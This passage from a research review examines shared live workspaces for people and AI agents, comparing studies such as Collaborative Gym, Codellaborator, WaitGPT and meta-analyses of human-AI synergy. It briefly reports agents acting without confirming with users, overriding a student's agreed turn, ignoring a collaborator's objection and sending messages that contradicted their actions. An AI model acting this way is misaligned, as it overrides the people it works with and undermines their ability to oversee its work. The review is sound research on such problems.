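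The example also shows why an agent can't take silence as approval. In step 3 the designer says nothing because she is busy, and in step 5 because she has no complaint. Son and colleagues suggest that an agent could pause between operations when the person's cursor approaches something the agent is working on. Four participants wanted a more direct signal, such as dragging the agent's character away to tell it to work elsewhere. CLEO had neither feature, so both ideas remain untested.

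### What the two studies can't show

Both studies were exploratory, meant to find out what designers do with such an agent, and their results are most useful as a description of the possibilities. The percentages come from 12 designers using one agent in one program over one day of tasks. Each designer contributed 12 to 33 turns, so a few people's habits could shift the totals considerably.

The decision model has had no independent test. Son and colleagues revised it until it accounted for the 255 turns they had collected, so a good fit to those turns is unsurprising. The designers also gave their reasons in interviews a day later. The video clips would have helped them remember what they did, but they may still have given tidier reasons than they had at the time.

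Neither study had a control condition. Designers may well have intervened in Study 2 partly because CLEO could recognize their edits, which Study 1's agent couldn't do, but Study 2 also had different designers, longer sessions, a stop button and the option of speaking to the agent while it worked. Son and colleagues didn't compare the finished pages with pages that designers made alone or by taking turns with the same agent, so the studies don't show whether working at the same time improved the designs.

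## Does live sharing give better results than taking turns?

Shao and colleagues compared live work with taking turns in Collaborative Gym. Three other experiments put the person and the AI in one workspace and instead varied whether the AI acted unprompted, how much it decided for itself, or whether the two could message each other.

### The same agent, with and without turns

Shao and colleagues created the turn-taking version by removing the notification protocol, which alerts the agent to changes in the workspace, and making the person and the agent act alternately. Either could skip a turn. An overlay on the web page disabled the person's controls during the agent's turn. Both versions used the same agent, running on GPT-4o.

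The team recruited 20 professional travel planners and 20 data analysts through Upwork, a freelancing site. Each participant did one session in turns and then a matching live session. After each session, they rated the result and their satisfaction, and at the end they chose between the two versions.

| Measure | In turns | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planning: rating of the result (0–1) | 0.81 | 0.84 |
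| Travel planning: satisfaction (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.95 |
| Travel planning: preferred this version | 30% | 70% |
| Data analysis: rating of the result (0–1) | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Data analysis: satisfaction (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.25 |
| Data analysis: preferred this version | 30% | 70% |

The ratings of the results barely differ. Participants rated them from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0–1 scale. With 20 people, two or three giving one extra point each would create a gap of 0.03. The gap in satisfaction is larger, and for travel planning it is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.012).

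In each task, people preferred live work by 14 to 6. If nobody had a real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time in a single task, and one at least as uneven as the combined 28 to 12 would occur about 2% of the time. So participants probably preferred the live version. But everyone used it second, after practising on a similar task and learning the agent's habits, and that practice may have made the second session go better whatever the interface.

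The overlay also made the turn-taking version stricter than most real ones. In an ordinary chat, the analyst can keep editing her spreadsheet while the AI writes its answer, but here she would have had to wait. The experiment therefore mostly tests the effect of being free to act while the agent works, and gives little evidence about whether seeing that work as it happens improves the result. One participant's comment fits this reading, since they valued that they "could step in anytime to guide it".

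Participants also judged work they had helped to make, and they knew which version had produced it, so someone who enjoyed a session may have rated the result generously. A stricter experiment would leave the page open to the person while the agent works, give half the participants the live version first, and ask strangers to grade the results without telling them which version produced each one.

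Shao and colleagues expect live work to help most when people want to shape the artifact directly or need fine control over it. They think ordinary chat is still fine for tasks that a conversation can complete.

### What the 86% figure compares

In the larger Collaborative Gym study, 99 people with a real need for a travel plan, a data analysis or a related-work section (the part of a research paper that reviews earlier studies) worked with the GPT-4o agent. They completed 150 live sessions, 50 for each task, and then compared the joint result with one that an autonomous agent had produced from their opening request.

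People preferred the joint result in 86% of travel plans (95% confidence interval 76% to 96%), 74% of data analyses (62% to 86%) and 66% of related-work sections (53% to 79%). The true intervals are probably somewhat wider, because some people contributed more than one session.

The comparison is between an agent working with a person and an agent working alone, so it doesn't test live sharing against taking turns. The autonomous agent had only the opening request. In one session, the user mentioned partway through that the flight should be business class with a bed that lies flat, which the joint plan could include but the autonomous agent never received. The win rates show that people's later input improves the outcome, at least in their own judgment, but turn-taking interfaces accept later input too. The user could have sent the same message about the flight in a chat and waited for a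 reply.

The writing task had the lowest win rate and the lowest satisfaction, at 3.06 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for travel planning and 4.06 for data analysis. Its users often knew the field and had firm ideas about how to organize the papers, so they had to direct the agent step by step. About 32% of their actions changed or searched the workspace directly, compared with 24% for travel planning and 21% for data analysis. Most of the writing users' other actions were messages. People use the freedom to edit when they have it, particularly when they know what they want, but the study didn't measure how much those edits improved the work.

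### Simulated users finished less

Shao and colleagues also ran the three tasks with GPT-4o playing the user. They gave this simulated user private information, such as a budget limit, that the agent could learn only by collaborating. Each agent could take at most 30 steps, and a task counted as delivered if the shared editor contained something at the end.

With GPT-4o as the agent, the autonomous version delivered a travel plan in 87.3% of cases, while the best collaborative version delivered one in 73.5%. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate fell from 99.0% to 94.1%. Data analysis showed a similar drop for all four models tested, but related-work writing showed no consistent drop.

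The researchers attribute this to pairs sometimes running out of steps because of poor communication or coordination. The results in their appendix don't fit that explanation well. None of the collaborative GPT-4o agent's travel-planning runs reached the step limit, yet more than a quarter produced no plan. The simulated user could end a session at any time, and may have done so before the agent had written anything.

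The plans that pairs did deliver scored higher. With GPT-4o, pairs averaged 0.667 out of 1, compared with 0.591 for the autonomous agent. But these averages leave out missing plans, which favors the arrangement with more of them. If a missing plan counts as zero, the GPT-4o pairs score about 0.49 and the autonomous agent 0.52. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pairs still score higher, at 0.64 to 0.57. So whether collaboration with simulated users gave better results depended on the model and on how bad it is to end up with no plan.

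Real people delivered a result in every session. The researchers attributed this to participants actively making sure the task got finished, which GPT-4o evidently did less reliably when it played the user.

### What went wrong in live sessions

Three of the researchers labeled the agent's failures in 150 sessions with real people. They found communication failures in 65% of sessions and, as mentioned earlier, failures of situational awareness in 40%. Shao and colleagues' abstract on the ICLR website gives 80% for situational awareness. That can't be right if the full paper's breakdown is correct, because the six kinds of failure under that heading would cover only 66% of sessions even if no session had more than one of them.

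The most common communication failure, in 33% of sessions, was that the agent gave no progress updates or didn't say when it had finished. In 29%, it acted without first confirming or announcing what it would do. In 23%, it worked on a task without telling the user, who then didn't know how far it had got. Shao and colleagues note that an interface could partly fix this last problem by showing the agent's actions as they happen. Better live visibility might therefore make up for some of the model's failure to communicate.

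The rates don't show that live work causes these failures. The researchers labeled only live sessions, so nobody knows how often the same agent would have gone quiet or lost track of a request while taking turns.

### Codellaborator: an AI that doesn't wait for a request

An AI with live access can offer help before anyone asks. *Assistance or Disruption?* tested this with 18 computer science students, who each wrote three small Python programs with three versions of the experimental editor Codellaborator. The order of the versions varied, and all three used the same GPT-4 model.

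The first version responded only to requests, as a chat or code-completion tool does. The second also acted unprompted, sending messages or editing the code when the student took certain actions, such as running the program. The third added a cursor and text caret for the AI, a bubble describing what the AI was doing, and chat threads attached to particular lines of code.

| Measure | Responds to requests | Acts unprompted | Acts unprompted, with visible presence and threads |
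|---|---|---|---|
| "Disruptive" (average, 1–7) | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Student's awareness of the AI's actions (average, 1–7) | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| Time to take in each AI response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |

The 18 students finished about equally fast with all three versions, so an unprompted AI made no measurable difference to speed, though a study this small could miss one. They took 16 minutes and 46 seconds on average. They passed every test in 50 of the 54 tasks, which left little room for one version to do better than another.

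The time students needed for each response did fall by more than 40%. The researchers suggest that well-timed help is easier to absorb. Another possible reason is that many unprompted messages contained little. When a student completed a block of code, for example, the AI often just acknowledged it and asked whether they needed anything else, which takes less time to read than an answer to a real question. The analysis also treated 857 exchanges as independent, although they came from only 18 people, so the difference is less certain than its *p*-value indicates.

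Both unprompted versions disrupted students more than the one that waited for a prompt. According to the paper's abstract, visible presence and context "alleviated disruptions", but the difference between the two unprompted versions could easily be chance (*p* = 0.131). Even if the difference is real, the study can't show that the cursor caused it, because the same version also added the threads.

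The study is more informative about when an AI should step in. It recorded 398 unprompted AI actions. Students used 53% of them, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. They responded most often when the AI stepped in after they pasted several lines of code (73%), wrote a comment in the code (69%) or ran the program (67%). Pasting code and running the program both mark the end of a small piece of work. Disruptions were most common while students were writing code to carry out a plan they already had.

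Some signals were easy to misread. If a student did nothing for 30 seconds, the AI could offer help, assuming they were stuck, but students said they were usually thinking. The AI treated comments in the code as possible requests, which often worked, but one student wrote comments only as notes to themselves. Some students selected code only to focus on it, and the AI took this as a reason to explain the code or check it for errors. In Horvitz's terms, the AI had more evidence about what the person wanted, but its estimate of the probability wasn't good enough to justify acting.

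Students also lost track of whose turn it was. In one exchange, the AI asked whether it or the student should write an import statement, a line that loads existing code. The student said they would. The AI replied that this was great, but then said it would write the line itself and did so.

### How much should an agent decide for itself?

An agent in a live workspace can wait for orders or act on its own. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (Salikutluk et al., 2024) compared several levels of autonomy in a computer game set in an office. A player and a robot had to sort the contents of incoming boxes. Only the player could pick up documents and only the robot could pick up their labels, so neither could finish the work alone. Someone also had to answer the doorbell before it timed out, or the team would miss a delivery.

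The robot followed fixed rules and used no language model. It came in four versions that differed in how it responded when it ran into a problem or noticed something more urgent. With no autonomy, it stopped or ignored the event. With low autonomy, it asked the player what to do. With moderate autonomy, it suggested an action and waited for approval. With high autonomy, it acted and then told the player.

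A fifth, adaptive version switched between these levels. For example, it answered the door on its own if it was free, but asked about a label if it was unsure which color the player needed. This is close to Horvitz's advice that a system should do less when it is uncertain. Fifty people took part, ten for each version, and each played three eight-minute rounds.

| Robot's autonomy | Average team score | Average number of commands from the player | Share of the robot's messages that players answered or accepted |
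|---|---|---|---|
| None | 206.0 | 30 | It sent none |
| Low | 197.4 | 31 | 27% |
| Moderate | 203.3 | 19 | 65.6% |
| High | 210.9 | 16 | 15% |
| Adaptive | 220.0 | 17.5 | 41.6% |

Teams with the adaptive robot had the highest average score, and Salikutluk and colleagues conclude that these teams did best. But none of the differences in score were statistically significant, and scores within each group varied by more than the gaps between the groups. Teams with the high-autonomy and adaptive robots accepted significantly more deliveries, partly because players had a limited field of view and couldn't always see the doorbell, so a robot that answered it on its own caught deliveries they were likely to miss.

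Autonomy more clearly affected how much the players had to direct the robot. A robot that asks and then waits works roughly like a turn-taking assistant. Players gave that robot about twice as many commands as the high-autonomy robot, and scored no better with it. The exact counts are doubtful, because for some versions of the robot the paper reports more commands than total interactions, even though the total should include commands. But both numbers fall as autonomy rises.

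Players left most of the low-autonomy robot's questions unanswered. Some said they missed its messages because they were concentrating on their own part of the task. They also disliked suggestions about what they should do. One was annoyed that the robot asked them to answer the door when they were already heading to that side of the room. To avoid this, a robot has to work out what the player intends as well as where the player is.

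### Two-way messages didn't help

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied theory of mind, the ability to infer what someone else knows, wants or intends. They used a cooking game in which a person and an AI agent made burgers in the same small kitchen and had to serve each order before it expired. Each could see where the other was, what the other was carrying and how far along the food was.

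The experiment tests whether messages add anything once the person and the agent can see each other's actions. They could see them in every condition, so the experiment doesn't compare live sharing with taking turns. In one group, both the person and the agent could send messages. In the second only the person could, in the third only the agent could, and in the fourth neither could. The analysis covers 68 people, with 16 to 18 in each group.

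The group without messages scored highest, and the group with two-way messages scored lowest. Each person played three games with an agent that had an extra module for inferring their intentions and three with an agent that lacked it, and Zhang and colleagues compared players' best scores with each agent. Without messages, these averaged 181 with the module and 177 without it. With two-way messages, they averaged 165 and 164. The groups with one-way messages fell in between. The largest gap between the groups is about 16 points, roughly the value of one lettuce burger, the lowest-valued on the menu at 15.

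The researchers report a significant effect of messaging and suggest that messages distracted the players. Players in the two-way group said that sending messages added to their workload. They had to click a button with the mouse to send each one, while using the keyboard to move their cook. The agent could write short sentences, but most players who received them found them hard to follow during the game.

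Yet nearly all the players who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game, so the two-way group can't have lost many points by sending them. The agent's incoming messages may have distracted them a little. With so few people in each group, the two-way group may also have had weaker players. Using only each person's best game makes this harder to judge, because it leaves out the games that went badly, where poor coordination would show most.

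Players' accounts of how they coordinated are perhaps more useful than the scores. Players paid attention to what the agent did and adjusted to it. Some who could read its messages said the messages helped them avoid duplicating work, but others noticed that its words didn't match its actions. This supports Dourish and Bellotti's view that people can pick up much of what they need from the work itself. It also matches the earlier point that an agent's actions are better evidence than its account of them.

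The module for inferring intentions raised the agent's average score from 115.5 to 136 when its partner was a simple program. With human partners it made no significant difference to the score, although players felt that the agent understood them better. One explanation is that people adapt to whatever partner they get, so a less perceptive agent lowers the team's score only slightly. This may be harder on the person, who does more of the adapting.

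It is hard for messages to be useful in a timed cooking game, because food can burn while a player reads them. The analyst with the sales chart can stop typing to read the agent's question without that risk, so two-way messages might work better in a document or notebook than they did in the game.

### Which results depend on the model?

The agents in these experiments are old by the standards of 2026. Codellaborator used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, Collaborative Gym's human sessions used GPT-4o from August 2024, and the cook ran on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. That model was too slow to choose each move, so fixed rules controlled most of the cook's behavior. The model revised the cook's plans only every 25 time steps in a 500-step game.

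As models improve, agents should lose track of fewer requests and misread fewer comments, but it's unclear whether live sharing or taking turns would gain more from this. If an agent rarely makes mistakes, the person has less reason to interrupt it, which would weaken the case for live work. But a more capable agent could also learn more from the person's edits and selections, which would make sharing the workspace more valuable.

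Other problems had little to do with the model. The office robot gave wrong labels because the researchers designed it to misjudge the color sometimes. Players mostly made up for these mistakes by changing their own plans or overruling the robot, so the mistakes hardly affected the team's score. A better model also would not give a player with two orders about to expire any more time to read its messages.

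## Do people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone?

In Collaborative Gym, people usually preferred what they had made with the agent to what the agent made alone. But nobody in the comparison worked without the agent, so the study can't show whether the pair outperformed the better of the two. Testing that requires scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the pair.

### Augmentation, synergy and effect sizes

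Suppose a person working alone scores 60 out of 100 on a task, an AI working alone scores 80, and the two together score 75. The pair shows augmentation because it scores 15 points higher than the person alone, but not synergy, which would require a score above 80. If only the score mattered, the person should leave the task to the AI.

It often also matters whether people do better with AI than they do alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this augmentation and note that it is a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A hospital that requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis mainly wants to know whether the AI improves the doctor's diagnoses. Someone who can choose to do a task alone, hand it to AI or collaborate needs to know about synergy, which is whether the combination outperforms the better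 of the two alone.

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as minutes, error rates or quality ratings. To combine them, researchers divide each difference by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores spread around their average:

*g* = (pair's average − comparison average) / standard deviation

The version called Hedges' *g* adds a small correction for experiments with few participants. If the standard deviation in the example is 20 points, *g* is 15/20 = 0.75 for augmentation and −5/20 = −0.25 for synergy. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.5 for augmentation means the average person with AI outscores about 69% of people without it.

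### Better than the person, worse than the better of the two

The largest meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many experiments) on this question is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which is built to update itself as new studies appear. Its results of 26 October 2026 cover experiments with generative AI, while their 2024 analysis covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI.

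| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair compared with the person alone | *g* = 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) | *g* = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | *g* = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | *g* = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | All 370 | 171 |

Both analyses found that AI helps people on average, but that people and AI together do worse on average than the better of the two alone. The analyses share few papers, so the second is close to an independent check on the first. Their intervals for synergy overlap, so the drop from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that collaboration has got worse.

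In the 2024 analysis, pairs did better on average than people alone, by 0.64, and than AI alone, by 0.30, though the second difference could be chance. Pairs still did worse on average than the better of the two, because that comparison uses whichever did better in each experiment, which was the person in some and the AI in others.

Part of the shortfall may come from the method. Researchers use the higher of two measured averages as the baseline, and when the person and the AI are about equally good, that average is often higher by chance. This makes the pair look slightly worse than it is. The bias can't easily explain a gap of a third of a standard deviation, since in many of the experiments either the person or the AI was clearly better.

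The synergy figure is based on a small part of the evidence, because fewer than 9% of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Those experiments may differ from the rest. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out the 8 of 54 experiments whose results differed most from the others, the figure shrank to −0.20, still reliably below zero.

Results also vary widely between experiments, and in both comparisons about 93% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance. The average of −0.35 is therefore a poor prediction for any particular person, task and AI. For augmentation, effects were larger in smaller experiments, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

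AI agents carried out almost every step of the 2026 analysis. They followed citations to 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and judged that 420 papers qualified after looking for the full text. They then copied out the averages, standard deviations and participant numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent from a different company's model family checked another 30. That agent agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the extracted results. Finding no wrong numbers is reassuring but weak evidence, because a sample of 30 would miss every mistake about 4% of the time even if 10% of papers contained one, and the checking agent might make the same mistakes as the agents it checked.

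### Why a pair can do worse than the AI

On tasks with right and wrong answers, a person and a stronger AI together outperform the AI alone only if the person corrects more of its answers than she spoils. For example, if the AI gets 80 of 100 cases right, and the person corrects 5 of its 20 errors but overrules 10 of its correct answers, the pair gets 75 right.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) sets out formal conditions under which people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone, and applies them to seven medical studies. This synergy appeared in three. In the other four, which involved MRI scans, heart traces and two kinds of endoscopy, the AI was better than the unaided experts, and the experts didn't correct its errors well enough to add anything. Seven studies are too few to show how often synergy occurs, but the results are consistent with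 the fact that an expert can only improve on a stronger AI by recognizing the cases it gets wrong.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task also know better when to trust it. They describe an earlier experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same interface and equally accurate AI on different tasks. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they got 55% right alone, the AI got 73% and the pair got 69%. When people identified birds in photographs, they got 81% right alone, the AI again got 73% and the pair got 90%.

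The 2024 analysis found the same pattern across its experiments. Pairs did better than either partner alone when the person was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's suggestion. That arrangement makes the pattern likely, because the person can overrule the AI even when the AI is better at the task.

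The newer results give less support to the idea that pairs outperform the better of the two when the person is stronger. Pairs outperformed people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the person was stronger. In the latter case the person alone is the better of the two, so skilled people can't count on a gain from working with a weaker generative model, even if they gained from the older systems.

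The kind of task matters too. In the 2024 analysis, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing from a set of options or giving a number (*g* = −0.27), but slightly better when creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The estimate for creative tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes, and the true effect could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically reliable. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can fill in. People use documents and design canvases mostly for creative work, so this is the most encouraging result for shared workspaces in either analysis.

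### Dividing the work

A pair can avoid giving the weaker partner the last word if each does the part they are better at. One experiment in the 2024 analysis, by Hemmer and colleagues, used an AI that classified images and also estimated how likely a person was to classify each one correctly. It kept the images it estimated it was more likely to get right and gave the rest to the person. The person alone got 67% right, the AI alone 75%, and the two together 84%.

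Only three of the 106 experiments in that analysis divided the work in advance. They contributed four effect sizes, with an average synergy of 0.22 and an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to support any conclusion.

By October 2026, experiments with some division of labor, such as separate subtasks for the person and the AI, had shown more augmentation (*p* = 0.005) and more synergy (*p* = 0.031) than experiments without it. These results are exploratory because Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature of the experiments separately and did not correct for the number of tests. If they had tested a dozen features that made no difference, the chance of at least one reaching a *p*-value of 0.031 or lower would be about 31%. The experiments that divided the work may also differ in other ways, such as using tasks that split neatly.

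A causal link is still plausible, and some shared workspaces already let people divide work in this way. Cocoa's users assign each step in advance, while CLEO's users divided the work as they went by taking over pending steps. But dividing work well requires knowing who is better at what, and people who have just started using a new model often don't know that.

The 2024 analysis coded features such as the type of task, the type of AI, and whether the AI explained its output or stated its confidence, but not whether the two parties shared a workspace or worked live. The 2026 analysis includes comparisons by task, by participants and by how the two worked together, but none between live and turn-based work. Both analyses therefore provide only indirect evidence about live workspaces. They show that a pair can easily do worse than the better partner alone. A shared workspace might narrow or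 widen that gap, since an analyst who edits a chart beside an agent works differently from a doctor who reads an AI's verdict on a scan and then decides.

### Making advertisements in a shared workspace

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) describes an experiment that did use a live workspace and was much larger than any in the previous sections. Ju and Aral built Pairit, a web page where two partners can chat, write text, choose or generate images for an advertisement, and see each other's changes as they happen. The numbers here come from the October 2026 version of the paper.

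In October 2024, 2,234 people in the United States spent 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The software randomly assigned them to work with another person or with an AI agent running on GPT-4o. Every ten seconds, the software sent the agent the ad's current text and image, the chat and the agent's earlier actions, and prompted it to act or wait. The agent could do everything a human partner could except submit an advertisement. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI until the end, though 94.5% of those with an AI had guessed.

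| Measure | Person with AI, compared with two people |
|---|---|
| Advertisements per person | 50% more |
| Quality of the text (rated 1–7) | 0.32 higher |
| Quality of the image (rated 1–7) | 0.14 lower |
| Raters' likelihood of clicking (rated 1–7) | No reliable difference |
| Variety of the text | Lower |
| Messages sent per person | 56% more |
| Direct edits to the text per person | 73% fewer |

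The 50% gain is per person. The paper's totals imply that each person working with an AI made roughly 5.8 advertisements, against 3.8 for each person with a human partner. Two people together therefore still made between seven and eight, more than one person with an AI. An employer choosing between a second employee and an AI would want the per-person figure, because the second employee has to be paid.

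Neither figure measures augmentation or synergy, because nobody in the experiment worked alone, as Ju and Aral acknowledge, and they didn't test the agent alone either. A person without any partner might have made six advertisements in 40 minutes, in which case the AI would have added nothing to speed and the human partners would have slowed each other down. Two people had to agree on each submission, while someone working with the agent didn't need its agreement because it couldn't submit. Ju and Aral point to other studies in which AI made people faster than they were alone, so some gain is likely, but this experiment doesn't show how much.

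Unlike in Collaborative Gym, the raters were outsiders, 1,168 people who judged mock-ups of the advertisements. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of them on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team performed about the same in clicks and in how long people then looked at the report.

Each extra point of text quality was associated with about 3.5% more clicks. Ju and Aral estimate that working with an AI raised the click rate by about 1% through better text. Since only about 0.14% of views led to a click, that is about one extra click per 70,000 views. They also write in their abstract that better images lowered the cost of each click, but that relationship was only marginally significant, and was no longer so once the analysis included the type of team.

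The records of what people did are more useful for understanding shared workspaces. People who worked with the AI could type into the advertisement at any moment, but they mostly sent the AI instructions instead. A typical message was "Can you generate an image with a professional looking person at a desk?" The AI wrote an estimated 58% of the text in these teams. That estimate attributes any sudden addition of more than ten characters to the AI, so it would also include text that a person pasted in.

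Ju and Aral conclude that task-focused messages made people with an AI partner more productive and improved their advertisements, while friendly chat did the opposite. But the study didn't assign people to a style of conversation, so those who stayed on task may have been more capable or motivated. The association with productivity is also tiny. Based on the paper's coefficients, someone who sent only task-focused messages would have made about half an advertisement more than someone who sent none. The link with quality is clearer, at about a third of a point on the seven-point scale for text.

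### When adding members lowers the score

Psychologists who study groups use the term "process loss" for the performance a team loses because coordinating takes effort or fails, as when two people slow each other down. Process loss could make a person who knows the data and an AI that calculates well do worse together than the AI would alone, if what the person knows never reaches the answer.

*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) looked for such a gain in Collaborative Gym, using 38 data-analysis tasks from archaeology, with questions such as which century saw the first peak in copper. An AI agent worked alone, with one simulated collaborator or with two. One collaborator had instructions to focus on variables and calculations, the other on what the question meant and whether the evidence supported the answer. The collaborators,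 which stood in for people, ran on the same model as the agent, DeepSeek V3.2. Running each task three times in each of 13 arrangements produced 1,482 sessions.

The researchers also tested two remedies. The first was a shared memory. Before starting, the team recorded who knew what, who would do what and what evidence the final answer needed, and everyone could consult this record later. The second was a rule that certain actions, such as editing the answer, took effect only after a particular member approved them. When the two remedies were combined, the team used its shared memory to decide which actions needed approval and from whom. When approvals were tested alone, the researchers assigned the approvers.

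| Team | No added structure | Shared memory only | Approvals only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and data analyst | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| AI and researcher | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| AI, data analyst and researcher | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The AI alone scored 0.71 out of 1. Without added structure, every team scored lower, and the team of three scored lowest even though its members exchanged the most messages. With both remedies, the three-member team rose from 0.63 to 0.76.

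The copper question shows how the loss can happen. In the team without added structure, the simulated data analyst asked the agent for broader evidence. Nothing required the agent to act on the request, so it continued with a smoothed version of the data and answered that the peak came in the 9th century BCE instead of the 35th. With both remedies in place, the analyst's check came before the agent edited the answer, and the team recalculated and reached a supported result. The designers Dourish and Bellotti studied managed without formal roles, but they could interrupt each other by talking, and a human colleague who ignores a reasonable objection usually has to explain why.

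These differences are small for the amount of data. The average scores have standard errors of 0.05 to 0.07, so a rerun on similar tasks could easily shift any of them by that much. The three-member team's gain of 0.13 is the clearest result. The drop from 0.71 to 0.63 is about one and a half standard errors, and the best team's lead over the AI alone, 0.76 to 0.71, is only one. Kotalwar and colleagues also describe the smaller gains as within the range of error. The remedies probably recovered what the larger team had lost, but there is little evidence that they made it better than the AI alone.

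On one measure, the two remedies recovered only part of the loss. A separate AI judge rated how well the evidence gathered in each session supported the final answer. The AI alone scored 0.28, the three-member team 0.19, and the same team with both remedies 0.23.

The simulation also leaves out the main reason to work with a person, who may know things the AI doesn't. Everyone in it had the same model's knowledge, so there was no one like the analyst who remembers that a customer placed the same order twice. Kotalwar and colleagues present the work as a way to find ideas worth testing on people. The simulated collaborators also had limited workspace awareness. They could read the chat and the current state of the workspace, but each received a history of only its own actions, while the agent received the whole team's. Some of the process loss might disappear if the collaborators had the full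 history too.

The remedies also have drawbacks for real people. Messages in the three-member team rose from about 6 per session to 18. Unlike a language model, people may tire of approving edits and start to approve them without checking them.

### A separate skill of working with AI

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) analyzes data from 667 people and reports significant synergy between people and AI. It also finds that the ability to solve problems with an AI is distinct from the ability to solve them alone.

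The meta-analyses compare the average scores of groups. Riedl and Weidmann instead used item response theory, which testing companies use to score exams. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person together, so someone who solves hard questions gets more credit than someone who solves easy ones. They estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with the AI, so they could examine who benefits after allowing for the difficulty of the questions each person faced.

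Riedl and Weidmann may not mean the same thing by "synergy" as Vaccaro and colleagues, who require the pair to beat both the person and the AI working alone. If the pair is compared only with the person working alone, an improvement shows augmentation but not synergy in this sense. Riedl and Weidmann's abstract doesn't give the size of the synergy or its baseline, so it doesn't by itself contradict the negative average.

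Both findings could be true even under the same definition. In the earlier example, the pair scores 75 and the AI alone scores 80. If half of the people reach 90 with the AI and the other half reach 60, the average is 75, which a meta-analysis would record as a loss. Yet half of these people achieve synergy, and an employer who could identify them would have them work with the AI and leave the rest of the work to the AI alone.

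Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at inferring and adapting to another's perspective did better with the AI, but not when working alone. The quality of the AI's responses also varied with how much a person did this from moment to moment. Someone who considers what the AI doesn't know is likely to tell it, for instance, that two identical orders are both genuine.

This is a correlation, and people who are good at taking another's perspective may differ in other ways, such as writing more clearly. Such differences are harder to use as an explanation for changes within a single person, because her writing ability stays much the same from one message to the next. But a moment of inattention could make her both consider the AI's perspective less and word her requests less carefully.

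## Can people catch an AI's mistakes by watching it work?

The main argument for visible steps is that an error is easiest to fix before anything depends on it. Suppose the agent deletes a genuine order from the analyst's spreadsheet in its fourth step, then spends sixteen more steps on the chart, a forecast and a summary for the sales director. If the analyst sees the row vanish and puts it back, the agent loses one step. If she finds the mistake at the end, she has to work out which later steps used the wrong total and have the agent redo them.

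To catch an AI's mistake by watching it work, a person has to be looking at the right moment, understand what the screen shows, recognize that it is wrong, and step in. The chance of catching a mistake is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. If each chance were 80% (an invented figure), the person would catch about 41% of mistakes (0.8⁴). So a display that greatly improves one step can still leave most mistakes uncaught.

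### Are people looking?

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) began their work on *WaitGPT* by interviewing eight people who had used ChatGPT to analyze data. An analysis usually took between half a minute and three minutes. Seven of the eight rarely opened the code while the model was writing it, and turned to personal matters or side tasks instead. ChatGPT encouraged this by hiding the code and showing only a percentage. But one interviewee found reading the code exhausting and preferred not to, so showing it might not have helped much. Six of the eight inspected the code afterwards, especially when the result mattered.

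Designers using CLEO had a canvas to look at instead of code, but they still left the agent alone at some point in 69% of turns. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) is about designing for brief waits like these.

### WaitGPT: a diagram instead of code

Xie and colleagues then built a tool, also called WaitGPT, to make an analysis easier to follow as it happens. As the model writes code, the software picks out each operation on the data, such as a filter or a merge, and adds it to a diagram. It also runs the code line by line, so the diagram can show how the tables change. Users can click on a table to see its contents. They can also change an operation's settings or ask the model about that operation.

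Twelve postgraduate students then judged whether the model's code was correct in ten analyses, six of which contained an error. Each student used the diagram for half of the analyses and ordinary commented code for the other half, so six people judged each analysis in each condition. Xie and colleagues report a success rate for each analysis. Converting these rates into counts and grouping them by type of error gives the following:

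| What was wrong with the code | Correct judgements with the diagram | Correct judgements with code only |
|---|---|---|
| It left something out (four analyses) | 14 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| It did something wrongly (two analyses) | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Nothing (four analyses) | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

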